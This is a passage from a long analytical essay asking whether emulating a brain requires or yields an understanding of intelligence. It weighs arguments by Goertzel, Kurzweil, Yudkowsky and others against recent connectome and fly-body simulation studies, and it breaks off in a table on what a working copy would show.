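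Goertzel also thought that the approach he preferred to explore might reach human-level intelligence before anyone emulated a whole brain. Proulx (2007) describes this approach in an online summary of the paper. Programmers would put talking parrots into Second Life, an online virtual world, and give each one a program for learning language and a built-in motive to use it correctly. The parrots would then learn from thousands of human users. Goertzel also complained that Kurzweil gave his predictions without confidence intervals. He defended Kurzweil's scenario as coherent and plausible, but it was one of several he laid out, and he had no stake in its being the right one.

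### Learning from the copy

In his more substantial reply, Goertzel expected researchers to copy the brain first and then develop a theory of the mind by studying the copy. They would scan human brains, run emulations made from the scans, study the emulations, and use the principles they found to build AGI systems that can improve themselves. If they stopped once the emulation was running, they would have what McDermott described, a mind on a machine and no theory of it.

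He had a good reason to think that this work would go faster than neuroscience does now. A neuroscientist with a living patient can record from only a small fraction of the neurons, can rarely change anything without risk, and can never repeat the same moment. An emulation removes these limits. The computer already holds the state of every modeled part, so researchers can save as much of it as they have room to store. They can switch a group of cells off and on again, or return the whole brain to an earlier state and restart it from there.

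The most useful advantage is probably that researchers can restart an emulation from a saved state. Suppose they want to know whether a group of cells helps a woman solve a puzzle. They save the state of her emulation just before she sees the puzzle, let her solve it, and note how long she takes. Then they restore the saved state, silence the cells, and show her the puzzle again. A living volunteer would remember the answer the second time, but the restored emulation has no memory of the puzzle. If the researchers also reuse the same random numbers wherever the model includes chance, the silenced cells are the only difference between the runs, so any change in her performance must come from silencing them.

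The collector with the old chess program could work the same way. He could change one number, play a thousand games against the original version, and put the number back. Eventually he would find the number that makes the program guard its king, and he might then guess its purpose. He could not have done this safely on the failing machine. This answers the critics' argument, because their conclusion covered only a copy that nobody had experimented on.

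It is harder to say how far such experiments would get. Brains have a lot of redundancy, so silencing one group of cells may have no visible effect because another group takes over. Researchers would then have to silence combinations of groups. If they divided the brain into 1,000 groups, they could silence each one in 1,000 runs, but there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. At a minute a run, on one machine working at the speed of a living brain, the pairs would take nearly a year and the sets of three more than 300 years. More and faster computers would shorten this a great deal, but researchers would still have to work out for themselves what to look for. Most of their findings would also show only that the copied brain cannot do a certain thing without certain cells. Goertzel's route depends on researchers being able to build a theory from such facts, and people can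 already test whether that is possible on simpler systems that they can inspect completely.

Goertzel raised the matter of consent, since the subject of these experiments would be a human mind. Consent is harder to establish here than with an ordinary volunteer. A person might agree to everything before the scan, but the emulation undergoes the experiments, and it may change its mind after a week. The researchers could then restore it to a moment before it objected, and it would agree again. The ability to undo changes makes an emulation very useful to science, but it also makes it hard to know how much its agreement should count. If researchers respect its refusals, they will be able to run far fewer experiments than the hardware allows.

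### Doing without the explanation

Cannon answered Allen and Greaves by arguing that the singularity does not require understanding, and his argument does not involve studying the copied brain. He reasoned that unless there is "something magical about carbon," a sufficiently detailed model of a brain will think, whether or not its makers know how. He added that people do not know how they themselves think either.

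That last comparison shows how little a mind depends on anyone having a theory of how it works. Drugs are another example. When Econlib (2005) posted part of an interview with Kurzweil, a reader objected that many important classes of drug worked in ways nobody understood, so there was little hope of understanding the conscious mind. The reader may have been right about the mind, but the drugs work anyway, so the example also supports Cannon's argument.

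Cannon's treatment of scanning is less convincing. He saw no reason why scanners could not record how the parts of a brain behave as well as their spatial detail, and he cited advances in functional magnetic resonance imaging. This technique tracks blood flow over seconds in blocks of tissue that each hold many thousands of neurons, so it can't show how one neuron responds to another. Better instruments might, but Cannon's argument depends on their existing or at least being in development.

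Kurzweil had once described much the same possibility. In his remarks in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that engineers could take a massive database of the brain and copy it into a computer "without necessarily understanding the full process." They would have to understand only the local processes, such as how a neuron responds to its inputs. He said that if they scanned his brain and ran the result in 2035, it would act like Ray Kurzweil and claim to be him.

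His evidence was an experiment at the Institute for Nonlinear Science in San Diego. Researchers there took a network of living neurons, from spiny lobsters according to Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, and replaced some of them with electronic ones. The mixed network passed through the same apparently chaotic firing as the original, settled into a stable pattern, and performed the same kinds of task. Kurzweil told the symposium that the experiment was not definitive. It suggests that engineers can imitate a neuron well enough for its neighbors to function as before, but it is much weaker evidence that errors too small to notice in a lobster's network would stay small across a human brain.

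In 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that Kurzweil would never admit that a general understanding of intelligence was necessary, or even that it could speed things up. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil liked to argue from brain modeling because it let him avoid the question of understanding, and because he found it easier to persuade an audience that scientists could model the brain than that they could understand intelligence.

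In 2008 Yudkowsky recalled asking Kurzweil about this directly. Kurzweil replied, in effect, that with brain modeling "we don't have to understand intelligence." Yudkowsky said that doing it without understanding would always be the most difficult way. Kurzweil answered that people were unwilling to believe anyone could understand intelligence, so he talked about brain modeling because it clearly showed that AI was possible. Yudkowsky gave only the gist of the conversation, from memory, but his account agrees with what he had written six years earlier. The answer he attributes to Kurzweil is also close to the existence proof that Goertzel found in the book.

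Yudkowsky then asked for a single historical case of people reverse-engineering a system by duplicating its smallest parts without understanding its higher levels of organization. In one near miss, Soviet engineers in the 1940s copied the American B-29 bomber almost part for part, but they already knew how to design bombers. He also thought that anyone who made real progress in modeling a brain would begin to understand it, and would soon see better ways to build a mind than imitating the human one. He noted that many early flying machines had feathers and a beak but did not fly.

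The economist Robin Hanson drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* ("ems" are emulated minds), he wrote that emulation seems more likely to pessimists like himself. Judging by progress so far, he expected understanding the brain's organization to take a very long time. But he thought the brain was a robust system for processing signals, so a copy could probably leave out most of its chemistry. Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree that copying is hard and still disagree about whether copying or understanding will take longer.

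Neither estimate is based on a measured rate. Yudkowsky's "always" looks too strong now that engineers have built capable language models without a theory of intelligence. But those engineers did not copy a brain, so the models are not evidence that Cannon's method will work.

### Why the replies do not combine

Goertzel wanted researchers to study the emulation because he did not think running it would be enough. If Cannon is right, they can reach the singularity without studying it. Otherwise, his argument gets them only as far as a running copy.

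The two accounts also lead to different timetables. Cannon's depends on progress in scanners and computers, which people can measure. Goertzel's also depends on how long scientists take to find the principles of intelligence once they have an emulation to study. Nobody has measured that or could have, and it might take a year or a century. Neither account supports a forecast that takes its date from Cannon's and its explanation of how machines become smarter from Goertzel's.

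A discovery could support one account and damage the other. Suppose a laboratory emulates a mouse that runs mazes just as the original did, but after ten years of experiments nobody can say how it finds its way. Cannon could cite the emulation as a success, while Goertzel would have to explain why a human brain should be easier to understand. If neuroscientists instead worked out the principles of intelligence from models of separate brain regions, long before anyone ran a whole brain, engineers could build AGI directly from those principles. Goertzel would have been right that people can understand intelligence, but the engineers would not have needed his emulation.

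A defender of the singularity can consistently argue that a copied brain will probably teach us how intelligence works and that, if it doesn't, copies may be enough. But anyone who relies on the second claim must explain, without using Goertzel's account, how copies that nobody understands become better than the people they came from.

### Whether Kurzweil made the mistake

Kurzweil's own writings mostly clear him of believing that copying a brain means understanding it, though for reasons that cause trouble for Goertzel. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil contradicted that belief by separating scanning a brain to understand it from scanning a brain to "download" it, his word then for copying a person. He called downloading the more controversial use, and he repeated that it required knowledge of local processes but "not necessarily all of the higher level processes."

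In the same essay, Kurzweil illustrated what he meant by understanding with Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system, which has five parallel pathways. Watts drew on studies of particular types of neuron and on the connections between regions, and he knew what each stage did. For instance, one type of cell detects sudden sounds, and another region calculates the difference in a sound's arrival time at the two ears. The program could locate and identify sounds with many of the properties of human hearing. Kurzweil cited an estimate that efficient simulations of this kind need about a thousandth of the computation that the neurons could in theory perform. He wrote that once researchers understood a region's algorithms, they could refine and extend them before building them into machines.

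By 2005 Kurzweil had become more doubtful about copying a brain without understanding it. He wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that one could in theory upload a brain without understanding its overall plan, but that in practice this was "unlikely to work." He also set much higher requirements for an upload than for a machine that merely performs at a human level.

| | Machine with human-level performance | Upload of a particular person |
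|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 10^16 | 10^19 |
| Bits of memory | 10^13 | 10^18 |
| What it has to reproduce | What each brain region does | The important details of each neuron and connection |
| Test of success | Passing the Turing test | Convincing a judge that it is that person |
| Date | By 2029 | End of the 2030s |

In his book, Kurzweil expects scientists to understand the brain before they copy one, but Goertzel's account reverses that order. Goertzel's abstract describes Kurzweil's scenario as one in which human-level AI "first arrives via human-brain emulation." But Kurzweil expected the machine of 2029 to be a functional simulation based on the brain's principles of operation, with the emulation of a particular brain following about ten years later. He repeated the order in an article for a Terasem journal, where he wrote that uploading "comes after some of the other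 developments." Goertzel admitted that Kurzweil "does not pose things in exactly this way," and the route Goertzel defended is largely his own.

Kurzweil also rejected tinkering with a brain that nobody understands. He quoted W. French Anderson, who compared scientists to a boy clever enough to take a watch apart, and perhaps to put it back together, but likely to ruin it if he tried to improve it. Kurzweil answered that tens of thousands of researchers were testing their models methodically, and that nobody was trying to rearrange the brain's parts without "a detailed analysis at each stage." He did not argue that the boy could copy the watch and experiment on the copies. When Allen and Greaves accused him in 2011 of planning to simulate a brain without understanding it, he said, in the reply that Hanson quotes, that this was "not my proposal." He was looking for methods in biology that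 could speed up work on AI.

This record is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that Kurzweil would never admit a need for understanding. Part of the disagreement may be about the word "understanding". Kurzweil meant knowledge of how the regions of the human brain work, whereas Yudkowsky meant a general theory of intelligence that would let someone build a mind without consulting a brain. Kurzweil may also have argued differently in front of an audience than he did in print. He came closest to Cannon's position in his remarks at the symposium and in those Yudkowsky recalled, but even there he claimed only that a copy could run without an explanation, not that the copy would itself be an explanation.

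So Kurzweil did not commit the fallacy in the form that Goertzel was rebutting, but he did take a smaller step of the same kind. In the interview that Econlib excerpted, he predicted effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and concluded that researchers would then fully understand the brain's methods. Whether that follows depends on the models. If they are all like Watts's, with a known job for every stage, researchers would understand a great deal. If some are networks that researchers have adjusted until the output matches the recordings, researchers could have a complete set and still be able to explain very little about how the brain thinks.

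The book has the same weakness. In it, Kurzweil wrote that a simulation able to pass the Turing test would confirm the theory of how the brain works. But a machine that works nothing like a brain might also pass, so passing would not show that its builders had the right theory of the brain, or any theory.

His doubts about copying a brain without understanding it create a problem for his defenders too. He thought nobody could tell which of a neuron's molecular details an upload must preserve without first knowing how the brain works. If he was right, Cannon's shortcut probably won't work. Goertzel's route may fail as well, because researchers would need at least some of that understanding before they could build the emulation meant to provide it.

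## Whether a brain can be copied without being understood

McDermott's main objection and the replies from Goertzel and Cannon concern what a working copy of a brain would be worth. All three writers mostly take for granted that engineers could build one before anyone had a theory of intelligence. Kurzweil, however, doubted in 2005 that this would work in practice.

People trying to copy a brain would first have to learn more about some aspects of it than others. A scientist can know how a synapse behaves without knowing how a brain region stores a memory, and can know both without knowing why people are intelligent.

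### Knowledge of the parts

Sandberg and Bostrom argued in their 2008 roadmap that the makers of an emulation need to understand the brain's parts and how they interact, but not the brain as a whole. If a computer has a good enough record of one brain's structure and state, and good enough rules for how its parts behave, it can apply those rules over and over, and thinking will follow without anyone having programmed it.

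Weather forecasters already work this way. They divide the atmosphere into boxes and apply the laws of pressure, heat and moisture to each one, and cyclones form in the model although nobody wrote a rule for them. But forecasters knew these laws long before they had computers, and they still have to approximate anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud.

A brain can be simulated at levels of detail that, in the roadmap, run from whole populations of neurons down to single molecules. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the roadmap estimates that simulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations a second, depending on the level. A computer just fast enough for the least demanding of these models would be a quadrillion times too slow for the most demanding.

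### Which details to keep

Kurzweil wrote that engineers would eventually recreate a person's salient details "to any desired degree of accuracy." The philosophers Proudfoot and Copeland (2012), in *AI's Promise*, criticized this claim, asking which details are salient and how much accuracy is enough. Engineers might have to scan neurons, or the tiny tubes inside neurons, or atoms, or even elementary particles, and nobody knows which. Proudfoot and Copeland quote McDermott, who said that however detailed a picture you had of the inside of a brain, "you wouldn't know which details were important."

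This is a strong objection to anyone who has only the picture, but modelers can also experiment. They can model a piece of brain with and without a particular detail, such as the direct electrical links between certain neurons, and compare both models with recordings from real tissue. Brains never respond in exactly the same way twice, so no model has to match a recording perfectly. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed ignoring any error smaller than this natural variation, which they called the noise floor. If the simpler model's errors are below the noise floor, the modelers can drop the detail.

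This procedure could show which details matter without showing why, so McDermott's point does not prove that copying requires a theory of intelligence, but it does mean that copying would be laborious. Zanichelli and colleagues list seven things an emulation might need: glial cells (brain cells that are not neurons), signaling peptides, hormones, ion concentrations, electrical links, the rules by which synapses change, and the diffusion of signaling molecules. Two details might matter only in combination, and testing every combination of the seven would take 128 models.

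An experiment on the roundworm shows how easily a modeler could leave out something important. Randi and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, activated the worm's neurons one after another with light, recorded the responses of other neurons in the head, and measured how signals traveled between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often did not go where the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they share no synapse with. A copy made only from the diagram would have missed this, and its makers could not have detected the error from the diagram. McDermott was right about the picture, but the researchers discovered the omission by stimulating cells and measuring the results, without needing a theory of how the worm makes decisions.

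Proudfoot and Copeland also questioned whether a computer can reproduce what a brain does. They suggested that the brain might be "a spongy swamp of chemical interactions" that mostly can't be described as computation, but said that no one knows. If the brain is like this, modelers' errors should stay above the noise floor however much detail they add. Nobody has modeled a whole brain well enough to find out.

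### What researchers have mapped and recorded

For these comparisons, modelers need a map of the brain's structure, which they get by slicing and imaging it after death, and a record of the same brain's activity, which they can only get while the animal is alive. The table gives the position that Zanichelli and colleagues reported in September 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
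|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, in several individuals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | Not given | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80 percent of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter of cortex, 0.2 percent of the brain | About a million |
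| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimeter of cortex, 0.00007 percent of the brain | About 100, from one probe during surgery |

The recordings are less complete than they look. Most of the large ones come from calcium imaging, in which a microscope detects a glow that rises and falls with a cell's activity. The recording of a million mouse neurons measured each one twice a second, but a spike, or electrical pulse, lasts about a thousandth of a second. Nobody has recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

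The maps also contain many errors that people have to correct by hand. In the human sample, software identified about 16,000 cells, but experts had fully checked only 104 of them when the data was released. Each check took more than three and a half hours.

The cost of mapping a neuron has halved about every five years for roughly forty years. The original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. At $100 a neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a fish. Correcting just the local branches of one large mouse neuron costs about $400. Software may soon lower that cost, since one new system lets people correct neurons 84 times as fast, according to its makers.

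Recording has improved faster, though not at the pace Kurzweil expected. Zanichelli and colleagues combine the number of neurons recorded with how often each is measured, and find about a hundredfold increase since 2008, or one doubling every two and a half years. Doubling every year, as Kurzweil assumed for brain data, would have produced an increase of about 130,000-fold.

More money and better software could close the gap in mapping, because dead tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary. Recording is also limited by physics, since light scatters in deep tissue and every electrode displaces some of the brain it measures. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. Anyone copying a human brain will therefore have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their shape and chemistry.

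### From structure to behavior

Some evidence suggests that copying a brain without understanding it can work. In a study that Zanichelli and colleagues call a landmark, Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope. Bigger synapses were reliably stronger. A modeler can use this rule to estimate a synapse's strength from its image alone, without knowing what the circuit does. Sandberg and Bostrom's argument depends on finding many more rules of this kind.

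The rules are hard to find by watching a brain, because different settings can produce the same activity. Take a very simple model neuron, which fires when its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its synapse, add up to more than a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > θ

If a modeler doubles every strength w and also doubles the threshold θ, the neuron fires at the same moments. No recording of its inputs and spikes, however long, can show which version is right. An experimenter can tell them apart by adding a small current c through an electrode. The first neuron now fires when the weighted sum of its inputs, plus c, exceeds θ. The doubled one fires when twice that sum, plus c, exceeds twice θ, so the current has only half as much effect on it. A copy with the wrong settings may therefore behave perfectly until something new happens to it, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments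 that switch neurons on or off as well as recordings of them.

They also propose a standard for a "minimal brain emulation," which a model has to meet before anyone asks how accurate it is. It covers seven features: the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, the ways connections change, the detail within each neuron, the chemicals that adjust whole circuits, and the length of the time steps. The scale runs from undemanding models, with random wiring, one type of cell and connections that never change, to demanding ones, with a complete connectome with verified synapses, connections that grow and disappear, and neurons divided into compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on a similar set of features, and none did well on all of them.

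### Human-sized simulations

Some researchers have nonetheless simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. Lu and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, ran 86 billion model neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took one to two minutes. In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* a run with the same number of neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They also cite a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 26 billion synapses and 9 million neurons modelled in more detail.

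These numbers are real, but most of the wiring in the human models is invented. Lu and colleagues took the density of neurons from magnetic resonance images made of cubes three millimeters on a side, each of which would hold nearly two million neurons at the brain's average density. They used a related kind of scan, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibers, to estimate the probability that a neuron in one cube connects to a neuron in another. A program then chose the individual connections. Feng and colleagues also generated their neurons and synapses from these two kinds of scan.

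One of their methods for saving memory shows how far such a model is from a copy of a person. The program does not have to store every synapse, because it can regenerate the connections by a fixed procedure whenever it needs them. This works because the procedure made up the connections in the first place. No such procedure could regenerate the connections a person acquired by learning, so someone copying that person's brain would have to measure and store them.

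A model with invented wiring can still be useful. Lu and colleagues adjusted theirs until its simulated blood-flow signals resembled those of people in a scanner, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. They then trained it to predict how people would rate emotional pictures, and its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.655. Feng and colleagues hope that models of this size will help researchers study brain disorders. But blood flow is a coarse signal, and many different wirings would fit it equally well.

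The hardware is closer to what Kurzweil expected than the wiring is. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. For a human brain's 86 billion neurons, that comes to between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 operations a second and one to three million gigabytes. Both ranges fall between Kurzweil's estimates for a machine that performs at a human level and for an upload of a particular person. But an emulation could need more, because the two kinds of model behind these figures leave out the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning. An emulation of either kind could not form a new memory.

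Kurzweil also measured progress in calculations per second, but raw computing speed is no longer the main obstacle. Feng and colleagues sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second, about 1 percent of their processors' peak speed. Much of the difficulty is communication, because model neurons send very small messages to scattered destinations at irregular times, and computer networks are built for large, regular ones. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, over the past two decades, the peak speed of processors has tripled every two years, while the speed at which chips exchange data has grown only 1.4-fold every two years.

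### Eon's fruit fly

The fruit fly is the best available test of whether a complete wiring diagram is enough to copy a brain. In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a cofounder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. A couple of days later, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The posts drew millions of views.

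Eon had combined three pieces of published work: a model of the fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues had built from the connectome, another group's model of the fly's visual system, and a third group's physics-based simulation of the fly's body, called NeuroMechFly. Signals from the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae or the smell of food, went into the brain model, and its output controlled the body.

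The most detailed criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body already had routines for walking and grooming, and that the connectome only switched them on and off. Even if the brain model sent a badly timed signal, the body would turn it into a neat step. The world in the video was also very simple, with perhaps only one sensible thing to do at any moment. The neurons that lit up on the right of the screen belonged to the visual model, while Shiu's model was steering the body.

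The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* gives a different account of the legs. It reports that Eon joined the pieces and trained them to walk like a fly using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts an artificial network by trial and error to earn a higher score. Eon had posted a technical description on its website but, according to The Transmitter, had not published the specifics of how it built the fly. Carboncopies and The Transmitter may both be partly right. On either account, the leg movements came from something other than the connectome, so the walking is very weak evidence of whether the brain model was correct.

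Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, largely conceded the point. He told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He also helped write *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with Zanichelli, where he disclosed that he owns shares in Eon. His brain model includes about 91 percent of the fly's neurons, enough to count as a whole brain in that report, but it treats each neuron as a single point and leaves out most of the chemicals that adjust how circuits work.

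Carboncopies accepts that it is worth finding out how much of a fly's behavior follows from its wiring alone, and calls the demonstration a minimal test of this. The group would want evidence from inside the model before calling it an upload. This evidence would show that the model has the same internal compass as a real fly, changes from one state to another as a fly does, and contains the memories of the individual that researchers scanned. Nobody had shown any of these for Eon's fly.

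### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team had been working since December to demonstrate the same problem. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, they posted *The digital sphinx* (2026), in which they gave a simulated fly the brain of a roundworm.

Researchers built a model of the worm's brain from its connectome, with 302 neurons and fixed connections, and set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. The fly's body had 148 sensors that reported the positions and movements of its legs and body. The researchers fed these signals at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, then placed an artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the 42 motors in the fly's six legs. They trained only this artificial network, using deep reinforcement learning, until the legs followed the movements of real walking flies.

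The fly walked with realistic joint angles and moved its legs in the right order, even though worms have no legs and a fly's brain is about 500 times the size of a worm's. Brunton and her colleagues concluded that their model was biologically meaningless and taught them nothing about either animal. They suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's connectome, because all the learning took place in the network that controlled the legs.

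The three reviewers for the journal *eLife* welcomed the warning but found the experimental evidence weak. One wanted the team to test their explanation by replacing the worm's connectome with a random network, shuffling its connections, or substituting some other simple system. Another pointed out that nobody had checked how much the result depended on the details of the wiring. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their nervous system may contain circuits that produce a rhythm, which walking also needs. For the same reason, the third reviewer doubted that the model was meaningless. The trained network might have found a real rhythm in the worm and turned it into steps, and the same approach might fail for a task such as visual navigation. The team had not revised the preprint when *eLife* published the reviews.

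The missing controls weaken one of Brunton's conclusions, because they leave open whether the worm's wiring contributed anything to the walking. They don't affect the other conclusion, that a fly can walk convincingly with the wrong brain, because one example is enough to establish it. Realistic walking is therefore not enough to show that a fly's brain has been copied, since a fly with a worm's wiring also walked realistically.

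### The same test with controls

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, made the kind of comparison that the reviewers wanted, though with a fly's connectome. Their model, FlyGM, uses the wiring of an entire adult fly brain to control a simulated fly body. At each step, every neuron v takes on a new state:

new state of v = f(sum over neurons u of W(v,u) × state of u, η(v))

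The connectome fixes W, the number of synapses from one neuron to another, with a minus sign if the synapses are inhibitory. Training determines everything else, including the function f, which all neurons share, and the networks that carry signals in from the senses and out to the muscles. It also determines η, a set of numbers for each neuron that represents properties the connectome does not record.

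The team trained three other controllers in the same way. The rewired version shuffled the fly's connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. The random version kept only the total numbers of neurons and connections. The third was an ordinary artificial network with no biological wiring and more adjustable numbers than FlyGM. The table shows the error in the fly's heading, in degrees, when it walked straight or turned.

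| Controller | Straight, 2 cm a second | Straight, 3 cm a second | Moderate turn, 3 cm a second | Sharp turn, 3 cm a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random connections | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The real wiring did best every time and learned fastest. The comparison was slightly unfair because the rewired and random versions treated all connections as equally strong, but Jin and colleagues report that the fly's connectome still did best when they removed its differences in connection strength. This is good evidence that the arrangement of a fly's connections suits controlling its body, and that a trained model can benefit from that arrangement.

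The result is much weaker evidence that FlyGM works the way a fly does. The rewired brain also walked, and its error when walking straight was less than three degrees larger than FlyGM's. The ordinary network did slightly better than the rewired brain in three of the four conditions, and all four controllers had first learned to imitate walking produced by a network of that ordinary kind. Training also set the properties of every neuron, and nobody checked them against real cells.

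Jin and colleagues' model, FlyGM, assumes that glutamate, one of the main chemicals neurons use to signal, excites the cells that receive it, while Shiu and colleagues' model assumes that it inhibits them. They cannot both be right about the same synapse, yet FlyGM walks well and Shiu's model correctly predicted many experiments on feeding and grooming. A model can evidently be wrong about whether a large number of connections excite or inhibit and still do what its makers want. This need not matter to Jin and colleagues, who wanted a good controller, but it would matter to anyone who wanted a copy of the brain.

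### How to recognize a copy

One of the *eLife* reviewers asked how Brunton's team would have known that their model was bad if they had not deliberately built it that way. If they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly, would anything in the results have shown whether the model was meaningful?

Zador and colleagues suggest judging a virtual animal by whether it copes with new surroundings, threats and tasks as the real one would. This is harder to pass than the digital sphinx's test, which only required it to reproduce movements it had trained on, but it still measures only behavior. ZAPBench, a test for models of the larval zebrafish, instead scores predictions of brain activity. A model receives ten seconds of recorded activity and predicts the next thirty for each of more than 70,000 neurons.

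Even good predictions of brain activity don't prove that a model works like the brain. Simeon and colleagues trained ordinary artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks predicted the activity of worm neurons for up to about 20 seconds without representing any of the biology that causes it. Zanichelli and colleagues would call these networks simulations. An experimenter could learn more by silencing the same cell in the animal and in the model and comparing the results. A network that had learned only the usual patterns couldn't be relied on to predict the effect.

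None of these tests requires a theory of how a fish or a fly thinks, but they all require a living animal to compare with the model. For a human brain, most of that comparison will be impossible. Researchers simulating one would have to take rules tested in worms, fish and mice, check them on small pieces of surgically removed human tissue, and assume they hold in the rest of the brain.

They could still test the finished copy by its behavior, and a person is easier to test this way than a fly. The digital sphinx walked because its trainers already had recordings of the walk. A woman about to be scanned could memorize ten random words and tell nobody. If her emulation later recites them, it must have got them from her brain, because no training data contained them. If the words were drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, the odds of guessing the list are one in 10^40. A correct recital would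 be very strong evidence that some of her memories had survived, even if nobody knew how the brain stores words. It would not show that the emulation had her temperament or judgment.

Sandberg and Bostrom therefore seem to be right that making or testing a copy does not require a theory of intelligence. But it does require a great deal of "knowledge of the parts". The makers have to know how each type of cell responds, which of its properties a scan must record, and how to estimate any the scan misses. Biologists lack this knowledge even for the worm, forty years after they mapped its wiring.

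The makers may need to know more than that if the first attempt fails, as it probably would. An emulation might start up and immediately have something like a seizure. The fault could be in any of a hundred trillion synapses, in the rule for one type of cell, or in some chemical that the model leaves out. An engineer who knows what each region does and what its normal activity looks like can narrow the search by testing the regions one at a time. Someone who knows only the rules for single cells can see that the copy is wrong but has little idea where to look. This is a good practical reason for Kurzweil's doubts.

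## Whether a working copy would count as solving AI

Suppose an emulation of a woman's brain works, and it recites the ten words she memorized before her scan. It also does her old job as a translator and argues with her sister the way she did. Nobody who exchanges messages with it can tell it from her. Whether its makers have solved AI depends on what they were trying to do.

### Three meanings of "solving AI"

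Some people who talk of solving AI want a machine that can do what a person does. Others want to know how to design such machines. Still others want to find out whether minds are computations, and for them AI is partly a hypothesis.

The ambiguity goes back to the 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College, which gave AI its name. *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), by the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport, quotes two passages from it. The first, at the beginning, is a conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The second, near the end, states the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The translator's emulation would solve that problem. It would give much less support to the conjecture, because its makers would have a precise description of her neurons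 but not of how she translates.

Kurzweil was mostly concerned with building the machine. In the title of his July 2006 talk, as Chao and Aggarwal recorded it, he promised AI capable of passing the Turing test within a quarter of a century, and the judges in that test do not consider how the machine was built. The philosopher David Chalmers also uses "AI" to mean a system with human-level intelligence. In *The Singularity*, a reply to critics of his own argument for an intelligence explosion, he wrote that brute-force emulation could produce such a system "without much theoretical understanding," and that the understanding could come later. By this standard the translator's emulation is AI, though it has her limits as well as her abilities and can't do calculus if she never learned it.

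A copy of a brain would not by itself give anyone the knowledge to design a different mind. Goertzel conceded this when he said that emulating a brain is not equivalent to solving AGI. Kurzweil wanted this knowledge too, and in 2005 he expected it to come before the copy.

McDermott was asking for more than a working machine. He wrote that duplicating a person so well that nobody could tell the copy from the original would not "confirm AI, let alone contribute to it." People confirm hypotheses and contribute to fields, so by "AI" he evidently meant both the hypothesis that minds are computations and the field that studies it. In *Reading McDermott*, a review of McDermott's book, Akman (2003) says that McDermott worked in AI to solve the mind-body problem, which means understanding how a brain can have experiences. Someone with that aim might learn no more from a machine that behaves like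 the translator than from the translator.

### What a perfect duplicate would confirm

McDermott defined computationalism as the view that a creature has a computational state, which someone could describe without saying what the creature is made of, and that this state determines its mental state. On this view, anything else in the same computational state would have the same thoughts and feelings. Chess is a rough analogy. A player can describe a position without saying whether the pieces are wood or plastic, and the position and the rules determine which moves are legal.

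Behavior can't establish the part of computationalism about mental states. Suppose the emulation has the translator's computational state but no experiences. It would still say that it is enjoying the music, because the state that produces those words in her produces them in the emulation too. Observers would therefore see and hear the same things whether or not that part was true.

McDermott's claim is clearly right about a duplicate made of living cells. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), the philosopher Tim Maudlin notes that physically identical brains are also computationally identical, so a computationalist expects a cell-by-cell duplicate of the translator to think as she does. Someone who believes that thought depends on the chemistry of living tissue expects the same, because the duplicate has the same chemistry. The duplicate's success would therefore give neither of them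 a reason to change their mind.

A working digital copy would be informative, because some people would have expected it to fail. How informative it would be depends on how much of the brain its makers left out.

| Copy that behaves like the original | Who would have expected it to fail | What its success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Living duplicate, made cell by cell | Hardly anyone who thinks that the mind depends on the brain | Nothing about computation |
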